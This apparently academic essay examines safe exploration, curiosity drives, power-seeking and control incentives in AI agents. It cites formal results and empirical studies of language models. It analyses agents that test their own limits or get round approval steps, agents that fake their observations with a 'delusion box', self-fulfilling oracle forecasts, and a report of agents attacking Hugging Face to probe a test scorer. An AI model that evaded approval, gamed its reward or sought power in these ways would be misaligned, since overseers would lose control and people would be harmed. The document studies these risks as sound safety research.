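SafeOpt assumes that trying one option leaves the others unchanged. In many environments, an action can remove every other option, which is dangerous for an agent that has to learn by trying things. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a strong version of this claim for asymptotically optimal agents. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as any agent could from the position it is in by then. This standard is weak in one respect, because an agent stuck in a trap still meets it by doing as well as possible from there.

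The demand is nonetheless dangerous because it makes such an agent try everything again and again. If the agent gives up a button for good after pressing it 99 times, it will not be optimal in a possible environment that would have looked the same so far but where the hundredth press brings the maximum reward forever. So it can't give the button up. The same argument applies to any course of action that it keeps having the opportunity to try. If one of those actions has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent survives 100 attempts with probability 37% and 1,000 attempts with probability 0.004%.

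The theorem covers every event, including the agent's destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning roughly that the agent no longer has any recognisable chance to bring it about. An asymptotically optimal assistant that keeps its access to the company's database will eventually delete the database, if deletion stays possible. The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward for ever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring.

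Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself. They mean the word for advanced agents in the real world, which would have to lose a huge amount of ability to reach that state, and they accept that it doesn't suit a chess program. For a constrained agent, being incapacitated in this sense can be the whole purpose of the constraint. If the company removes the assistant's power to delete the database before the assistant starts, the theorem no longer implies that the assistant will delete it.

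Another option is to give up asymptotic optimality. A Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward explores only while it expects exploring to increase that reward. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the date will never come. At the start, trying the second action once has a value of about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the date will never come. Trying again then has a value of less than 0.46, so the agent stops and never finds out whether the second action has started to give 1. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable behaviour given the dangers of exploring.

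### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose the action and observing what happens. The more information Mentee expects to gain from handing over control, the more likely it is to do so. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. Mentee is idealised, because it has to keep track of every environment that a computer could simulate.

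The mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues agree that this would be better if the mentor could reliably recognise danger. But people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think to try anything so complicated. They might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed such a sequence.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) works out how many questions an agent needs to ask a mentor. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what she would do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids a catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe. The agent never observes the payoffs, only whether a catastrophe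 occurred. Its regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps minus its own.

They assume that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as good in a very similar one. Even so, they first show that if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor falls towards zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor would be safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right action. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them, and the small risks from guessing add up.

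The outlook is better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Their algorithm has two parts. A standard learning method predicts what the mentor would do, and checks itself by asking her at random times. Before following a prediction, the agent also checks whether it has ever seen her take that action in a similar situation. If it hasn't, it asks. The first part keeps mistakes rare, and the second keeps each one small. If n numbers describe a situation, then apart from constants and logarithms

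regret ≤ T^(−1/(2n+1))

questions ≤ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

With T equal to a million and n = 1, these upper limits are a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions, or one question every ten steps. With n = 10, they are a regret of about 0.5 and questions on 72% of steps. A real agent might do much better, but the limits suggest that an agent in a complicated environment would need to ask often to have a guarantee of this kind.

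An agent with a job to do needs to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could do both when some actions are irreversible. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that it can if it is able to ask a mentor for help. They start from a problem they call Heaven or Hell, in which one untried action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Alone, it could find out only by choosing one, and it couldn't undo that choice, so no agent can guarantee a good result without help. An agent that asks the mentor can avoid the mistake and remember the answer for similar situations. Over time, both its average loss compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks fall to zero.

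These guarantees depend on the agent noticing when a situation is unfamiliar, which can be hard. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray look alike, but if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, an agent that compares only their sizes will treat them as the same case when it should ask the mentor. The mentor also has to be available at every step, so a strict limit on questions would remove the protection.

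The agent in these results learns which action the mentor would choose but nothing about the payoffs of the actions she avoids, so it is guaranteed only to do about as well as she does. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which the agent can do better than a mediocre mentor. That result requires the mentor to take only safe actions and to have some chance of taking the best one, so that the agent eventually sees it.

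## What does an agent with an inquiry drive do when it can do little?

An agent with an inquiry drive goes on looking even when it can do nothing with the answer. Suppose the assistant earns a bonus of λ for every bit it learns about the fault in the sales report, on top of its payoff from the repair. As before, the two faults are equally likely, the log shows which one is real, reading it lowers the payoff by 0.3, and the assistant's choice of repair goes through with probability p. The log yields 1 bit, so the assistant reads it if

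0.5p + λ > 0.3

A bonus of 0.2 lowers the threshold for p from 0.6 to 0.2. With a bonus of 0.4, the assistant reads the log even if p is zero, meaning the company ignores every repair the assistant proposes.

Allowing the assistant to act only through its report therefore doesn't stop the drive. The drive stops affecting behaviour only when the agent can't choose what to observe or compute. If the company sends the assistant one log each morning and gives it nothing else to open, the assistant still receives the bonus but has no decision that the bonus could change.

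Computation matters because an agent can learn from records it already holds. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since the early 1990s, proposed rewarding an agent for finding a shorter description of its own history:

reward = L_old(h) − L_new(h)

Here L_old(h) is the number of bits the agent needs to store its history h using its old model of the world, and L_new(h) is the number it needs using an improved model. An assistant that can't open any new files could still earn this reward by noticing that every failed report in its records fell on the first day of a month.

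### Four drives and two coins

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, compares several quantities that researchers use as inquiry drives. Four of them matter most here:

- **Prediction error** rewards the agent for observations that it failed to predict. For an agent that predicts with probabilities, this is the surprise −log₂ P(o), where o is the observation.
- **Learning progress** rewards a fall in prediction error. It is the agent's average error before it updates its model minus its average error afterwards.
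- **Information gain** rewards a fall in uncertainty about the hidden state. It is H(μ) − H(μ_o), where H measures uncertainty in bits and μ_o is the agent's belief after it observes o.
- **Empowerment** is the greatest amount of information that the agent's actions A can carry into its later observations O. It is the maximum of I(A; O) over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, where I(A; O) is the number of bits about A that someone could recover from O.

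These drives lead to different behaviour in an agent that can only choose where to look. Suppose a machine repeatedly flips a red coin and a blue coin, and the agent can watch only one each time. The agent knows the red coin is fair. The blue coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the agent thinks both are equally likely.

On the first flip, each coin has an even chance of landing heads, so each yields 1 bit of surprise. The red coin yields no information gain, because the agent already knows its bias. The blue coin yields about 0.53 bits of information about its bias, because the other 0.47 bits of surprise would remain even if the agent knew the bias.

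Suppose the blue coin lands heads. The agent is now 90% sure that the coin favours heads, and gives a second heads a probability of 0.82. A second flip would yield, on average, 0.68 bits of surprise and 0.21 bits of information gain.

| Drive | Red coin, any flip | Blue coin, first flip | Blue coin, second flip | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | Watches the blue coin at most once, then the red coin for ever |
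| Learning progress | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 | Watches the blue coin |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.53 | 0.21 | Watches the blue coin |
| Empowerment | 1 | 1 | 1 | Switches between the coins at random |

An agent that seeks prediction error gets stuck on noise. Once it has seen the blue coin land, the red coin always surprises it more, although the agent can learn nothing from it. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after an agent that stops exploring to watch random static. An agent that seeks learning progress or information gain avoids this problem because it can't get any better at predicting a coin it knows to be fair. Its rewards from the blue coin shrink as it becomes sure of the bias, so if looking takes any effort, it eventually stops.

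An agent rewarded for information gain avoids noise only if the reward measures what it learns about something lasting. Belikov notes that a fair die yields about 2.6 bits on every throw if the hidden state is the result of the throw. Likewise, an assistant rewarded for learning about each new sale could read the sales feed indefinitely, whereas one rewarded for learning about the sales program would stop reading once it understood the program.

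Belikov also describes a common remedy for the noisy TV problem. The designer trains a model to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it, then measures novelty or surprise using only the features that this model relies on. These features leave out anything the agent can't influence, such as static. But the remedy looks unsuitable for an agent that can only choose where to look. The model can infer which coin the agent watched from the colour alone, so training wouldn't lead it to record heads or tails, and the agent would ignore the one thing it could learn about the blue coin.

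An agent rewarded for empowerment isn't interested in either coin. The colour it sees always reveals its choice, so it has 1 bit of empowerment both before and after it learns the bias. If it earns that bit as a reward, it does best to keep choosing at random, because a predictable choice would carry less information. Belikov compares this to an agent that becomes obsessed with flipping a switch that has many settings.

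Limiting what an agent can do directly reduces its empowerment. If the machine shows the agent only the blue coin, the agent's empowerment falls to zero, although it can still learn the bias. If the assistant proposes one of two repairs, and each is carried out with probability p and otherwise leaves the files visibly unchanged, its empowerment over the files is p bits. A reward for empowerment therefore gives an agent a reason to gain new abilities, while a reward for information gain does so only when those abilities would let it learn more.

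An agent that considers one step at a time can miss empowerment when the effects of its actions are delayed. In one of Belikov's examples, the agent makes two binary choices, and after the second, the environment shows whether they differed. Neither choice alone has a detectable effect on the next observation, but together they give the agent 1 bit of empowerment. This resembles the tiger problem, in which two listens were valuable only in combination.

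### Knowledge-seeking agents

Other researchers have studied agents with an inquiry drive and no other goal. Laurent Orseau defined an entropy-seeking agent in 2011, and in 2013 he, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined an information-seeking one. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes both in the same notation.

Each agent starts with a list of possible environments, which in the most general version includes every environment that a computer could simulate. It gives each environment ν a weight w_ν, which is its probability that ν is the true one, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Its probability for the next observation e is then an average over the environments:

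ξ(e) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(e)

The entropy-seeking agent's utility is −log ξ, where ξ is the probability it assigned to its observations, so it prefers observations it considered unlikely. The information-seeking agent's utility is the reduction in the uncertainty of its weights. Orseau and his co-authors thus made surprise and information gain complete goals, so an agent with either goal never has to choose between exploring and earning a reward.

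The agent can be unsure of an observation because it doesn't know which environment it is in, or because the environment itself is random. Aslanides and colleagues explain that in a deterministic environment, uncertainty can come only from the weights the agent gives to possible environments, so an entropy-seeking agent, which seeks unlikely observations, also seeks knowledge. In a random environment, the same agent will watch the red coin.

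Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, summarise earlier proofs that both agents eventually learn their environment perfectly. Orseau's proof for the entropy-seeking agent covers deterministic environments, while the proof for the information-seeking agent also covers random ones. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter show that the information-seeking agent doesn't treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. They also show that it avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, where it would have little left to learn.

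For a constrained agent, "perfectly" can apply only to differences that its permitted actions could reveal. An assistant can't tell from logs alone whether a slow backup delays the sales program or the reverse, so an information-seeking assistant that already knows how often each job runs late has no reason to read another log. An entropy-seeking assistant keeps reading because it can't predict which jobs will be late and so gets about 1.47 bits of surprise every night, but it never gets closer to learning which job delays the other.

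A programmer could not build either agent exactly. But Leike and Hutter prove that an ordinary program can approximate a nearly optimal policy for either agent when the agent plans over a finite period. The program gives successive answers that eventually settle on the right one, but in general nobody can tell when they have settled.

Designers can also use the drive to help an agent earn reward. Lattimore's agent BayesExp normally maximises expected reward, but whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, it follows the information-seeking policy for a while. Leike and Hutter note that this is enough for its average performance to reach the best possible in the long run, which a purely reward-maximising Bayesian agent doesn't always achieve.

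### Agents that can fake their own observations

An agent with little power over the world may still control what it sees. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device the agent can program to replace its observations of the world with anything it likes.

Ring and Orseau argue that most agents would use the box. An agent that maximises an observed reward would set the box to show the highest reward all the time. An agent whose goal is to observe a certain result would set it to show that result. An agent rewarded for accurate predictions would set it to show something constant, which it could predict without error. A knowledge-seeking agent would have no lasting use for the box, because it already knows what it has set the box to show and can learn something new only from the world outside.

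The argument is about deterministic worlds. If an entropy-seeking agent also had a source of random numbers, it could connect the source to the box and watch the output forever. An information-seeking agent would gain nothing from the output once it knew how the source worked.

A rule that keeps the assistant from changing the sales program might still let it change the filter it uses to read the logs. The assistant has a reason to filter out errors if its reward depends on how few the logs show, but doing so would lower its reward if the reward depends on how much it learns about the program.

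### Active inference

Active inference, a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, combines an inquiry drive with ordinary goals. Friston and colleagues (2015), in *Active Inference and Epistemic Value*, score each plan by adding a pragmatic term and an epistemic term:

score = E[log P*(o)] + E[H(μ) − H(μ_o)]

P* is a probability distribution that represents the agent's preferences by giving high probability to the observations it wants. The pragmatic term is therefore high when the agent expects to see what it wants. The epistemic term is the agent's expected information gain. If the company ignores all of the assistant's proposals, and the assistant has no preference about what the logs contain, the pragmatic term is the same for every plan. Only the epistemic term then differs between plans, so the assistant reads whatever it expects to be most informative.

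The formula adds the two terms with equal weight, but the modeller's choice of P* still determines how much information is worth relative to a correct report. Suppose the assistant prefers a correct report to a wrong one by odds of 9 to 1. In natural logarithms, a correct report then scores 2.2 higher than a wrong one, and a log that identifies the fault has an epistemic value of 0.69. If we ignore the log's practical use, the assistant should read it as long as doing so raises the chance of a wrong report by less than about 32 percentage points. If the modeller sets the odds at 99 to 1 instead, the limit falls to 15 points. Sharper preferences therefore have the same effect as a smaller bonus λ.

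Researchers also disagree about where the epistemic term comes from. Active inference starts from the principle that agents minimise free energy, a measure of how poorly their model fits what they observe. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2021) argue in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that the natural way to extend this measure to future observations discourages exploration. If they are right, the inquiry drive is an extra assumption and doesn't follow from the principle.

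### Do language models have an inquiry drive?

In all these formal agents, the designer writes the drive into the agent's goal. A language model could acquire such a drive during training without anyone intending it, and researchers would then have to infer it from what the model does.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current agents built on language models explore at random and not out of curiosity. They would reserve the word for systems that meet up to five commitments:

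1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, as opposed to predicting its own output.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly for how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context window, which is the text that the model can take into account at one time.
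5. It decides for itself what to investigate.

An agent that meets the first four criteria is curious about a subject that someone else has set. The fifth applies only to open-ended work. In the paper's example, two agents study a new material, but only one counts as curious. That agent predicts what each possible experiment would show under each hypothesis, and runs the one it expects to learn the most from. The other generates varied hypotheses, tests them in any order, and adds the failures to its context.

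Some systems that researchers describe as curious fail these tests. A training method called Curiosity-Driven Exploration rewards a model for responses to which the model assigns low probability, so it encourages varied writing whether or not the model learns anything about its environment. The agent Voyager stores the skills it acquires, but it chooses its next action for the task reward rather than for what it might learn.

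Amayuelas and colleagues say that WorldLLM, another research system, meets the first four commitments. It keeps hypotheses in plain language about how its environment responds, revises them as it goes, and chooses actions using a reward based on its predictions. Prediction error worked best as the reward, and learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. The advantage of learning progress in the coin example therefore depends on how accurately the agent can measure its own progress.

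They also reply to three objections. One is that a language model's predictions already improve as its context fills with observations. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two commitments, but reply that it doesn't make the model choose actions in order to learn, and that the improvement is lost when the context is gone. They cite a 2026 paper in which Elmoznino and colleagues trained an agent to choose the observations from which a fixed model would learn most. This worked only when the agent's actions didn't change the environment, which is the case for an agent that can only observe.

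Another objection is that agents with tools already interact with their environment. The reply is that an agent can run commands and read the results without improving any prediction. The remaining objection is that reinforcement learning stores what a model learns in its weights. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that this happens between tasks, too late to affect what the agent investigates during a task.

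The paper has no experiments, so its replies rest on how the systems work. When the relevant computation may be hidden inside a model, Amayuelas and colleagues conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. Meeting their standard is different from having an inquiry drive. A model that read every file it could and then forgot them all would fail the fourth commitment but might still have the drive. An agent that investigates only to do its job better can meet the third commitment without having the drive.

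### The questions that models ask

A chatbot without tools can do little but answer and ask questions, so its questions are one place to look for an inquiry drive. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) collected questions from four public sets of conversations. They used the language model GPT-5 mini to separate curiosity-oriented questions, such as "What assumptions are you making?", from requests for details, offers to continue and other kinds of question. Human annotators agreed with the model 92% of the time about which questions were curiosity-oriented.

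Borah and colleagues report that 17–28% of all questions were curiosity-oriented. The total includes quiz items, role-play dialogue and other text that they later discarded because it wasn't really addressed to the user. Their counts of the remaining questions give higher shares, of 39% in the WildChat conversations, 29% in ShareGPT and 21% in LMSYS. (People wrote the replies in the fourth set.)

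These questions are weak evidence of a drive. Asking about a user's assumptions can also help a model give a better answer, and Borah and colleagues say they don't attribute any inner state to the models. The questions depended heavily on what the user had just written, which suggests the models were largely following the user's lead. In WildChat, about 70% of the questions that followed an argument were curiosity-oriented. The models are also old, and include GPT-4 and the first two versions of Claude.

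A drive to ask such questions wouldn't necessarily help users. Borah and colleagues had 50 people compare direct answers with questions of both kinds. They usually preferred the direct answer, but more often chose the curiosity-oriented question as the one that would make them want to continue. They also judged whether each curiosity-oriented question was useful, based on whether it aroused curiosity, was appropriate and wasn't a burden. They found 18 useful and 39 not useful, and their votes on another 36 were inconclusive.

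### What models choose to learn

A better test is to let a model choose what to learn and see whether it tries to learn at all. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, using a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player picks one of six potions and guesses its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. The game then shows either the potion or an empty flask. It ends with a surprise test on all six recipes. The 175 human players, whose data came from an earlier experiment, got no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes. Molinaro and colleagues ran five language models 50 times each on a text version.

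Here, a player with any of the information-based drives should leave a potion once it has solved it. Repeating a recipe that works yields no surprise, learning progress or information gain, because the result never varies. A first guess at an unsolved two-ingredient potion has a 1 in 12 chance of being right and yields about 0.41 bits of information on average.

| Player | Successful turns | Correct on the surprise test | Turns repeating the previous potion | Variety of potions chosen (maximum 1.79) |
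| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and brewed it again and again. Its median test score was one sixth, which is what a player who knows exactly one of the six recipes would get. People usually worked out one recipe after another and then practised them in rotation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stuck to the first potion on the list, mostly without solving it, so it wasn't repeating a recipe because it had worked. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, moved between potions but learned little.

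When Molinaro and colleagues asked GPT-5 to reason before each choice, its success rate rose to 99%, but its test score rose only to 32% and its choices became even less varied. The main pattern held when they replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or nonsense words, although Claude did much better with the acrobatics. It also held for a newer model, GPT-5.4, which played the same on-screen version as the human participants.

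These results are evidence against a strong inquiry drive in GPT-5 and Qwen3, since the models would have lost only a few empty flasks by leaving a solved potion. The results don't rule out a weak drive, because a model may assume that a player is supposed to succeed, and that assumption could easily outweigh a mild interest in the other recipes. Molinaro and colleagues also ran GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting in the main experiment.

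Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much more like an agent with an inquiry drive. It learned nearly all the recipes without being told to, and it got every test question right when it reasoned step by step. But it could also have learned them for instrumental reasons, if it expected someone to eventually ask for the other potions.

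## Do constrained agents have reason to investigate their own limits?

An agent may not know everything it can do. The company in the sales example has told its assistant which repairs it can propose, but the assistant may also have an option that nobody has mentioned, such as a script that runs without approval. Searching for such an option is also a way of seeking information, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what the agent wants and how it searches.

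### Trying and asking

Suppose an unlisted option exists with probability q and would add g to the agent's payoff. Trying it costs c. If the option isn't there, the attempt also loses L, perhaps because it breaks something or because the company reacts by withdrawing other permissions. The agent tries when

qg > c + (1 − q)L

With q = 0.1, g = 10, c = 0.2 and L = 5, the left side is 1 and the right side is 4.7, so the agent doesn't try. Trying would make sense only if it thought the option was at least about 35% likely.

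Asking an employee whether the option exists also lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2 but risks nothing, so the agent asks. This assumes that the employee will let the agent use the option. If he would do so only with probability r, asking is worthwhile when rqg > c, which here means r > 0.2. An agent that expects him to refuse has no reason to ask, so a company that wants its agents to ask must sometimes let them use the option.

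An agent that values staying within its limits gains nothing from an option outside them (g ≤ 0), so it won't try one, however likely it is to exist. It may still ask the employee, because an option the employee grants is within its limits.

Tighter restrictions can increase g. Suppose an unlisted repair is worth 0.9, and the assistant thinks the two faults are equally likely. If it can use L, R and S, its best payoff is 0.8 and the unlisted repair adds 0.1. If the company has banned S, its best payoff is 0.5 and the unlisted repair adds 0.4. Removing listed actions can never reduce the gain from a given unlisted one, because it cannot improve the best alternative.

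Approval has a similar effect. If a blocked repair is worth nothing, an assistant that knows the right repair would gain 1 − p by getting round the approval step. At the rates Anthropic reports for Claude Code, that is 0.03 for a single command and 0.39 for a plan. (An agent like the robot in the off-switch game could lose by doing this, because the overseer's refusals catch its mistakes.)

An inquiry drive gives an agent another reason to investigate its limits. At q = 0.1, finding out whether the option exists yields 0.47 bits. An agent with a bonus of λ per bit and no use for the option (g = 0) would ask about it if λ were above about 0.43 and try it if λ were above about 10. Making an agent indifferent to extra powers may therefore not stop it from testing its limits if it also values the answer for its own sake.

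### Is information useful for almost any goal?

Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that some means are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. This claim is called instrumental convergence. Bostrom's list of such means includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, technology and resources. Later writers added power, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also lists greater knowledge of one's environment, including the people in it.

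Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a formal version that covers information. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) it can bring about. One position gives more power than another if it makes all the same lotteries available and more. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, he draws them at random in a way that favours no outcome over any other. He proves that an agent that maximises expected utility is more likely to choose the position with more power. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses that position with probability 1.

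Tarsney concludes that free information can't shrink the set of lotteries available to an agent, because the agent can always ignore it, as in Good's theorem. In the sales example, an assistant that can only guess between two repairs will produce a correct report half the time, whichever it chooses. With a perfect log, an honest assistant can make the report correct every time, and a saboteur can make it wrong every time.

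The number of goals the log is useful for depends on the available actions. Suppose the possible outcomes are a correct report, a wrong report and last week's figures, and the agent is equally likely to rank them in any order, with no ties. The two faults are again equally likely.

| Actions allowed | Goals for which a perfect log is useful | Share of goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L, R | All | 1 |
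| L, R, S | All except those that rank the old figures first | 2/3 |
| L, S | Those that rank the old figures second | 1/3 |
| S | None | 0 |

Banning S increases the number of goals for which the log is useful, while banning R reduces it. Information may well be useful for almost any goal, but only if the agent can still take the actions needed to use it.

Tarsney limits what he claims his results predict, because information is hardly ever free and real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. He proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one an agent with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one to 25%, leaving the other nine equally likely. An agent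 that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally prefers the first position, while an agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where that outcome's chance can be 25% rather than at most 11%.

Tarsney's results are more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. That chance would tempt most agents unless they already had very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to pursue it. The results are much less informative about an agent surrounded by others that can resist it, which is the usual position of an assistant whose company controls its permissions. Tarsney also doesn't claim that training gives agents anything like random goals.

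### From useful to pursued

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is more sceptical. He distinguishes what would be useful to have from what would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. Similarly, a large g isn't enough to meet the condition for testing a limit, which also depends on q, c and L.

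Gallow also allows an agent to care about both what it does and how things turn out, so it might prefer not to know something, which weakens the case for seeking information. Suppose the assistant has only the two repairs and distinguishes four outcomes: the report is correct or wrong, and the assistant did or didn't read the log. If the strength of its desire for each outcome is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, as Gallow assumes in one of his results, the probability that it reads a perfect log is about 70%. If it cared only about whether the report was correct, it would always read the log unless it was indifferent between a correct report and a wrong one.

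Gallow finds that agents with randomly drawn desires tend to choose acts that leave less to chance, that preserve their desires, and that give them more choices later. He finds no bias towards improving their own thinking. He suggests that doing so seems, if anything, to leave more to chance, because the agent can't foresee what it will choose once it thinks better. The sales log example leaves more to chance in one way and less in another, since the assistant can't tell beforehand which repair it will propose but can be surer of getting the report it wants.

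In one of his examples, an agent that wants only paperclips gives up a great deal to stay ignorant. It will soon choose whether to hand over one paperclip, and a perfectly reliable predictor has already given it 100 if she foresaw that it would hand one over. If the agent learns her prediction, it will keep its paperclip, because its choice is no longer evidence about whether it got the 100. She will have foreseen that too, so it gains nothing. If the agent doesn't know the prediction and treats its own choice as evidence of what she foresaw, it hands the paperclip over and gains 99 overall. So if it can't trust itself to stick to a plan, it will give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, which still leaves it with a gain of 9. Predictors like this are rare, but the case shows that whether information is useful to an agent depends on how it makes decisions as well as on its goal.

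Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent can have several goals at once. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He stresses degree too, since most people pursue some money but very few pursue it in ways that greatly harm others. Similarly, an assistant with a reason to read one log doesn't necessarily have a reason to read every file it can reach.

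Thorstad argues in part that language models understand which methods people would object to. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and it said it would not, on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about how agents behave during a task, since a model can give the right answer in conversation and then act differently. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

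### Curiosity as a reason to gain abilities

A curious agent might want more abilities even if learning were its only goal. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, argues that curiosity pushes an agent to expand what it can sense and do. If its senses, actions, memory or computing power limit how much it learns, it should relax whichever limit holds it back most, if the gain justifies the resources required.

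His model rewards learning progress and subtracts the costs of observing, acting, computing and remembering. Three capacity parameters describe the agent's limits: c^O for observation (how much its sensors take in, for example), c^A for action, and c^C for computation. The agent can influence all three. At each step it takes an outward action U, which affects the world, and an inward action V, which affects the agent itself. Its capacity to observe then changes according to

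c^O_{t+1} ~ p(· | c^O_t, V_t)

which means that the next value is random, with probabilities that depend on the present value and the inward action. The other two capacities follow the same pattern.

The two slow jobs from earlier show how the pressure could arise. The assistant can find out which job delays the other only by running tests, and the answer would give it one bit of information. If the tests used no resources, an assistant with a bonus of λ per bit would give up almost λ for permission to run them, even if the company would never let it fix either job. In the same position, an assistant that wanted only faster jobs would give up nothing if nobody would listen to it.

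Csaky's hypothesis H2 is that an agent able to spend resources on its own interfaces will improve them to increase its long-run learning and control, and will stop when the gains no longer justify the resources. He proposes a score from 0 to 1 that is higher the less the interfaces limit the agent. If H2 is right, the score should rise and then level off. An agent that never improves its interfaces despite clear gains would count against H2, as would one that always spends too much on them, no matter how many resources they take.

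H2 is a conjecture in a working draft, and testing it would need some care. An agent that wanted only correct sales reports would also acquire better sensors if they helped, so acquiring them is a sign of curiosity only if the agent has no other use for what it learns. The agent also has to guess how much it would learn with an ability it has never had. Csaky says he can't predict what goals he would form if he could see in four dimensions, and an agent that can't estimate g has little basis for deciding what to give up for it. If nothing the agent does affects its capacities, V drops out of the equations, so the drive can't widen them however strong it is.

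### When an agent benefits from control

Influence diagrams can show where a constrained agent has reason to investigate its own limits. Everitt and colleagues define value of control, a counterpart to value of information, which a variable has if the agent would benefit from being able to set it. This requires a path of causal arrows running forwards from the variable to the agent's payoff, because influence, unlike information, can't flow backwards along an arrow.

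Everitt and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn. He would benefit from controlling the weather, because it affects the grass, but his decision doesn't affect the weather. He would also benefit from a more accurate forecast, because it would improve his decision. He would gain nothing from controlling whether his newspaper arrives. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable only if the agent's decision can affect its payoff through that variable, as Mr Jones's decision can through the grass.

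An assistant's permissions affect which repairs it can make, and so how the report turns out. It would benefit from controlling them, but it has an incentive to change them only if its actions can affect them, for example by editing the file that lists them. Locking that file prevents this without changing the assistant's goals. But if an employee adjusts the permissions in response to what the assistant tells him, the assistant can still affect them.

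### Systems that only answer questions

Designers can try to block more of these paths by limiting a system to answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called such a system an oracle in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

The difficulty is that people act on the answers. Suppose the assistant forecasts tomorrow's sales and earns a reward for accuracy. If it forecasts low sales, the shops may order less stock and so sell less, which makes the forecast come true. The assistant then has a reason to choose forecasts for their effects on the shops.

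Everitt and colleagues list counterfactual oracles among the designs that remove such incentives. A counterfactual oracle earns its reward only on occasions when nobody sees its answer. The forecast can't affect sales then, so the assistant does best by reporting what it expects to happen without a forecast. This works only if the answer stays hidden, the company can check it afterwards, and the assistant cares only about its reward for the current question.

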